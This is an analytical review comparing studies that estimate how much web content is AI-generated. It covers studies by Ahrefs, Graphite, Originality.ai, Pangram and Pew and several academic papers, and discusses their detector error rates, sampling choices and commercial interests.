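In April 2025, Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 English-language pages, each from a different website. Law (2025) reported in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* that 74.2% of them contained AI-generated text. Only 2.5% were wholly AI-generated, while 71.7% mixed AI and human text and 25.8% were wholly human-written.

Comparing this with Graphite's half requires the share of pages that are mostly AI-generated. Law splits the mixed pages into bands: 25.9% had 11% to 40% AI text, 20.5% had 41% to 70%, and 15.5% had 71% to 99%. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all pages or only of the mixed ones. If they are of all pages, between 18% and 39% of pages were mostly AI-generated, depending on how many in the 41% to 70% band were above half. If they are of mixed pages, the range is 14% to 28%.

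By Graphite's definition, Ahrefs found less AI writing than Graphite did, even though Ahrefs' headline number was higher. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this. Ahrefs included all kinds of pages, such as shop pages and company home pages, and took one page per website. A site with 10,000 AI-generated articles can appear only once in Ahrefs' sample but has 10,000 chances to appear in Graphite's. Ahrefs also selected pages that its crawler had newly found, and some of those may have been online for years.

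The 74% is the less reliable number because one wrongly flagged passage can make a human-written page count as containing AI text. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human passages, and the errors are independent, a human-written page with 20 passages has a 33% chance of at least one flag. Law gives no error rates and no results for pages from before ChatGPT, so nobody can tell how much of the 74% comes from such errors.

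### LinkedIn and Medium

Originality.ai's highest recent figure is for LinkedIn. In *LinkedIn AI Content Study*, Gillham (2026), the company's founder, classified 81.2% of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 as "Likely AI". The posts came from searches on nine topics and had at least 100 words. Gillham applied a "15% AI Allowance", which presumably means a post can contain a little AI text without counting as AI.

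Gillham describes a rise from roughly half in late 2024 to 81%, but the earlier samples were different. eWeek's *Study Reveals Over 50% of LinkedIn Posts Now Machine-Generated* reported 54% from a study of 8,795 posts from 2018 to October 2024. PPC Land's *Over half of LinkedIn posts are now likely AI* reported 53.7% for 3,368 posts from 2025, all by 99 influential profiles. People with large followings may use AI less than the average person whose post appears in a topic search, so the change of sample may explain some of the increase.

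Pangram got about half that figure at nearly the same time. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, users of Pangram's browser extension agreed to share results for roughly a million posts they had scrolled past on five platforms. On LinkedIn, 41% of posts over 250 words were fully AI-generated. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives 30% for posts of 50 to 250 words.

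Pangram's figures leave out AI-assisted posts, which Originality.ai's looser threshold probably includes. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that 41% is probably a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. Gillham argues that feed data give more weight to popular posts, and that a repeated search is narrower but easier to compare from month to month. The comparison is easier only if the sample stays the same.

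WIRED's *AI Slop Is Flooding Medium* (2024) reported that Originality.ai judged just over 40% of 473 articles from 2024 on the blogging platform Medium likely to be AI-generated. Medium's chief executive, Tony Stubblebine, disputed the importance of the result but estimated that AI-generated posts had increased tenfold that year. The Decoder reported that Pangram, in its 2026 data, classified 28% of shorter Medium posts and 31% of longer ones as AI-generated. The lower percentages do not show a decline, because Pangram counted posts that its users saw and Originality.ai's sample was small.

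### How much AI text appears in search results

AI-generated articles can make up a much larger share of what companies publish than of what people find. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Surfer classified 14% of the English articles among them as mostly AI-generated and the rest as mostly human. The AI-generated share was 7% among articles in first position and 18% among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited in their answers.

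Correcting for Surfer's error rates in the first Graphite study lowers the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% in first position to about 3%.

Graphite contrasts the 14% AI share in Google results with the half of new articles that are AI-generated, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Google results include many articles from before ChatGPT, which would lower the AI share even if Google treated new human and AI articles alike. Graphite also found that human pages ranked higher than AI pages that appeared for the same search term. That comparison is fairer, though older and better-known sites may both rank higher and use less AI. Graphite warns that it is hard to isolate the effect of one factor on ranking.

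A newer Ahrefs study, *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026), found that 17.8% of pages in the top three search positions in June 2026 had at least half AI text, including 5.3% that were wholly AI-generated. The share with at least half AI text rose from 16.5% in first position to 21.2% in tenth, a much gentler slope than Graphite's. Pages with little or moderate AI text appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with more. Law's explanation is that AI-generated pages tend to be worse, and that sites relying on them may be newer or less established.

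Search Engine Roundtable's *Be Careful With Google When Publishing AI Content* (2025) reported that an earlier Ahrefs study found some AI text in 86.5% of top-ranking pages. Only 4.6% of those pages were wholly AI-generated. The definition of AI content matters when comparing this study with Graphite's, because an article with a few AI-written sentences counts towards both Ahrefs' 86.5% and the 86% that Graphite classed as human.

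Originality.ai has the longest series. Its *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results* covers the top 20 results for 500 informational searches, such as "what are carbohydrates", using Internet Archive copies of the pages from 2019 onwards. The company counted a page as AI if its detector scored it at least 0.5 out of 1. A later Hindi version extends the results to September 2025.

| Date | AI share of top 20 results |
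|---|---|
| February 2019 | 2.3% |
| December 2023 | 8.5% |
| March 5, 2024 | 7.4% |
| September 2024 | 11.5% |
| October 2024 | 18.0% |
| January 2025 | 19.1% |
| July 2025 | 19.6% |
| September 2025 | 17.3% |

Originality.ai's 2.3% figure for 2019 must be almost entirely false positives. The jump between September and October 2024 is suspicious because it accounts for most of the increase since March of that year. A change in Google's ranking or a new version of the detector could have caused it, but Originality.ai gives no explanation. Since then the share has stayed between 16% and 20%, close to the results from Graphite and Ahrefs.

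The AI summaries that Google shows above its results also cite AI-generated pages. Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* examined the pages cited in these summaries for 29,000 searches about health, finance, law and politics. Originality.ai's detector classified 10.4% of the pages as AI-generated and could not classify another 15.2%, for example because they were videos or had too little text. Excluding the unclassified pages, the AI share is about 12%.

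### Commercial interests

All of these companies can gain from the attention their figures attract. Originality.ai and Pangram sell detectors, and alarming figures give people a reason to buy a detector. Ahrefs published its 74% figure just before it released its detector to customers, and Law used the article to announce the product. Graphite sells marketing services, so evidence that cheap AI articles rank badly helps it justify charging for something better. Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero let Graphite use their detectors for the second study. GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* calls the work a partnership and uses the result to promote GPTZero.

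This is a reason to look closely at what each company chose to count and put in its headline, as with Ahrefs' "any AI text", but it is not evidence that anyone invented results. In its second study, Graphite lowered its estimate and dropped the claim that AI was producing more new articles than people, which made its findings less dramatic. The independent audits described earlier also support the accuracy of Pangram and GPTZero on plain AI text.

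Graphite has published the detectors' results for every article but withheld the web addresses, to avoid identifying companies that may be publishing AI text. Outsiders can therefore recalculate its averages but cannot read the articles or run another detector on them.

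## Random samples of archived web pages

Three studies from 2026 drew random samples from web archives, so their results cover many kinds of page, not only articles or search results. Dolezal and colleagues measured new websites. Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues measured all pages online and got very different results with the same detector model.

| | Dolezal and colleagues | Pew Research Center | Visokay and colleagues |
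|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Archive | Wayback Machine | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Period | August 2022 to May 2025 | January 2021 to July 2026 | January 2019 to August 2026 |
| Sample | 33 monthly samples | 490,000 pages from 49 crawls | 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls |
| Languages | English | English | All |
| Text scored | Longest paragraph, at least 100 words | All text on the page | Main text, at least 500 characters |
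| Detector | Pangram v3 | Open Pangram | Open Pangram and Binoculars |
| Corrected for detector errors | No | No | Yes |
| Latest AI share | 35% of new websites | 10% of all pages | 24% of all pages |

### New websites

A random sample from the Wayback Machine would contain too many pages from popular sites and from years when the Internet Archive was copying more of the web. Dolezal and colleagues therefore balanced their sample by date of first copy, file type, domain ending and the page's depth within the site. They took one address per website, so a site that publishes thousands of AI-generated pages counts only once.

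The share of new websites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35% by May 2025. About half of those were fully AI-generated. The 35% comes from a smoothed curve and has no reported margin of error.

The 100-word minimum probably makes this figure too high as an estimate for all new websites. But some sites that the Archive first copied in 2025 had gone online earlier, when fewer people used AI, and including them lowers the figure.

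### Pew's 10%

Pew Research Center's 10% figure comes from its latest crawl sample (July 2026). The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) gives the figure as 9.6%.

The increase has recently sped up. The flag rate on .com pages rose about one percentage point every six months, from 1.6% in the first half of 2023 to 6.6% in the second half of 2025, then jumped to 9.4% in 2026.

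Pew compares its 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites, but the match is partly luck. The earlier figure is for websites that were new in about May 2025, whereas Pew's covers pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including some from early 2023, when AI text was still rare. Pew's figure also covers only pages with a date in their code, which are more likely to be news articles or blog posts than shop listings.

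### AI text by language and type of site

Visokay and colleagues wanted enough pages from both famous and obscure sites to compare them. They ranked sites by PageRank, which gives a site a higher score when many well-linked sites link to it, and divided them into six groups. From each crawl, they sampled up to 20,000 sites across the groups, then random pages within each site, about 72,000 pages in all. They weighted the results so that each group counted in proportion to its actual number of pages.

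An estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. The estimate was 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for pages that mix English with another language and 17.0% for pages without English.

AI text was most common on the least-linked sites, at 27.5%. These make up 90% of all sites and include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. On the most-linked sites, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, the share was 11.6%. The gap hardly changed after adjusting for language, page length and domain type. People who mostly visit well-known sites therefore probably see a smaller share of AI text than the 24% estimate.

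### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

The two Common Crawl studies agree about which domains have the most AI text but not about how much there is.

| AI share | Pew Research Center, 2026 (English) | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 (all languages unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| English pages | 10% | 32.8% (English only) |
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
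| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Correcting for detector errors only slightly narrows the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% estimate. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.72, Pew's figure rises to about 13%. It would reach 32.8% only if Open Pangram detected just 28% of the AI pages in Pew's sample.

Such a low sensitivity is unlikely, because Pew also ran 62,370 pages from seven crawls through the commercial model Pangram 3.3 and got similar overall shares. If Open Pangram were missing seven in ten AI pages, the stronger model should have found many more. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, but mostly because neither flagged them. Pew's agreement statistics imply that more than a third of the pages Open Pangram flagged were not flagged by Pangram 3.3, which flagged about as many others. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the classification of any one page.

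The correction by Visokay and colleagues does not explain the gap either. Open Pangram's sensitivity was 0.72 on the RAID benchmark, but in their fitted model it is above 0.9 for English pages after 2021. At that sensitivity, an AI share of 32.8% means that Open Pangram flagged about a third of English-only pages before any correction, roughly three times the share that the same detector flagged in Pew's study.

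The minimum length probably explains much of this difference. Visokay and colleagues excluded captures under 500 characters, which removed 42% of them, while Pew reports no minimum. If the rule removed the same share of English pages and none of those pages contain AI text, including them would lower the estimate from 32.8% to 19%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they say the range "brackets" it.

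The language categories may differ too. If Pew's English sample includes bilingual pages, it should be compared with the 27.6% calculated from Visokay and colleagues' figures for all pages containing English. Including short pages would lower that to about 16%.

Another difference is the cut-off, which Pew set at 0.2 out of 1. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind Open Pangram, found that a cut-off of about 0.04 best separated human text from text with any AI involvement, though it used a larger version of the model. If Visokay and colleagues chose a cut-off well below 0.2, they counted many lightly edited pages that Pew did not.

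The studies also gave the detector different text. Pew used everything on the page, including menus, footers and cookie notices, while Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text. Menus could dilute the signs of AI in a short article and push its score below the threshold. Long pages may also be a problem, because Pangram trained the model on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Pew does not say how it handled longer pages, but if its software cut them off at that point, the detector may have received the menu and little of the article.

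Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors and allowing for short pages leaves estimates of about 13% and 16% to 19%. The cut-off and the text preparation could explain the remaining gap, but nobody has measured their effects. Running both set-ups on the same few thousand pages would show how much each choice matters.

### How certain the 24% is

Visokay and colleagues give a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. If their model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true share is in this range, but some of those assumptions are hard to check.

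The weakest one concerns sensitivity, which the researchers had to take from benchmarks. Their model could make a single adjustment to that value, applied to all pages after 2021.

If two detectors make independent errors, the overlap between their flags helps estimate how many AI pages each one misses. But Binoculars, the second detector, adds little here because its estimated sensitivity before the adjustment is 4.6%, compared with 34% to 73% on the benchmarks.

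The researchers fitted the model in 17 ways to test their assumptions.

| Version of the model | AI share, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reported version | 23.6% |
| 14 versions with other settings | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| Detector accuracy stays the same after 2021 | 27.7% |
| AI share stays the same throughout | 5.2% |

The 5.2% estimate is not a serious alternative. In the version that produces it, the whole rise in flags has to come from changes in the detectors. That version also fits the data far worse than the others and implies that Open Pangram performs worse than chance on English pages. The version that gives 27.7% also fits clearly worse than the reported one.

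The results of a smaller pilot are more worrying. Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate change gradually from crawl to crawl instead of only once, and the estimate for the latest crawls fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

The low end of that range seems unlikely. For only 10% of English-only pages to contain AI text, Open Pangram would have to wrongly flag about 27% of the human-written ones, six times the pre-2022 rate. But the researchers ran the more accurate Pangram 4 only on pre-2022 pages, so they couldn't directly check the false alarm rate on recent ones. Testing 5,000 pages from 2026 would cost about $750 at Pangram's list price.

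The interval is also too narrow because the model does not fully account for similarities between pages on the same site. If one page of a small business site is AI-generated, the others probably are too, so ten pages from one site provide less information than ten from different sites.

Non-English pages add uncertainty. Their estimated AI share ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the 15 versions that let both detector accuracy and the AI share change. The model card for Pangram's *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* lists only English as a supported language, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the researchers' test sets covered.

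The English-only estimate stays between 32.2% and 33.6% in the same 15 versions. Every version uses the same flags, based on the same extracted text and cut-off, so the narrow range does not resolve the disagreement with Pew.

### Faster growth or a plateau

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. Graphite, by contrast, found that the AI share of new articles had stayed at about half since early 2025.

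The AI-generated share of all web pages can keep rising for a while after the share of new pages has levelled off. Suppose that a fifth of all pages are replaced each year, that half of the new ones are AI-generated and that the web starts with no AI text. The AI share of all pages is then 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24.4% after three. It rises more slowly each year because some of the pages that disappear are AI-generated too. A plateau in the AI share of new pages should therefore slow the growth in the share of all pages.

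The comparison is a little fairer when it starts before the plateau. Yearly growth equals the share of pages replaced times the difference between the AI shares of new and existing pages. In the first period, Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles averaged perhaps 35%, while about 9% of existing English-only pages contained AI text. In the second period, these averages were about 50% and 24%. The difference was 26 points in both periods, so growth should have stayed about the same, but it rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year on English-only pages.

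One possible reason is that Graphite counts only articles. Nearly four-fifths of the post-2021 increase that Visokay and colleagues found came from the two least-linked groups of sites. Much of the new AI text on those sites may be in service pages and product descriptions. Site owners may also be using chatbots to rewrite old pages, which would raise the AI share of all pages but not affect Graphite's count of new articles if the pages keep their original dates.

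An increase in false positives could also explain part of the acceleration. On bilingual pages, the AI share went from growing 2.7 percentage points a year to growing 9.2. These pages account for nearly half of the overall acceleration, and they also had Open Pangram's highest false-positive rate before 2022.

However, false alarms on bilingual pages cannot explain the faster growth on English-only pages, and Pew also found a faster rise on .com pages in 2026 using a different cut-off. Growth has therefore probably accelerated, but it is uncertain by how much, and no one has yet confirmed the acceleration with another company's detector on a random sample of all pages.

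### Dependence on one company's detectors

All three studies rely mainly on Pangram's models, which tend to miss the same texts, so the studies' agreement that AI text is spreading is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. On the RAID benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught.

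Pangram also supported two of the studies. It gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant to use its paid detector. They say they applied only after their own tests had led them to choose Pangram, and that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Visokay and colleagues received free credits and say that Pangram neither directed their research decisions nor reviewed their materials before release. Pew mentions no support from the company.

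These disclosures ease concerns about influence, but all three methods could still undercount text from a popular new chatbot if Pangram's models fail to detect it. Graphite's study offers some independent support for the early rise because detectors from Copyleaks and GPTZero showed a trend similar to Pangram's, though only for new articles.

### American newspapers

The share is much lower in a count limited to newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues used Pangram to check 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. About 9% contained AI text. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* divides this into 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. Pangram is closely involved here too, since its chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the paper with Russell and Karpinska.

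These articles were all new, so their AI share is best compared with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites a few months earlier. The AI share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Pangram suggests that many local papers have turned to AI because they have lost money and staff.
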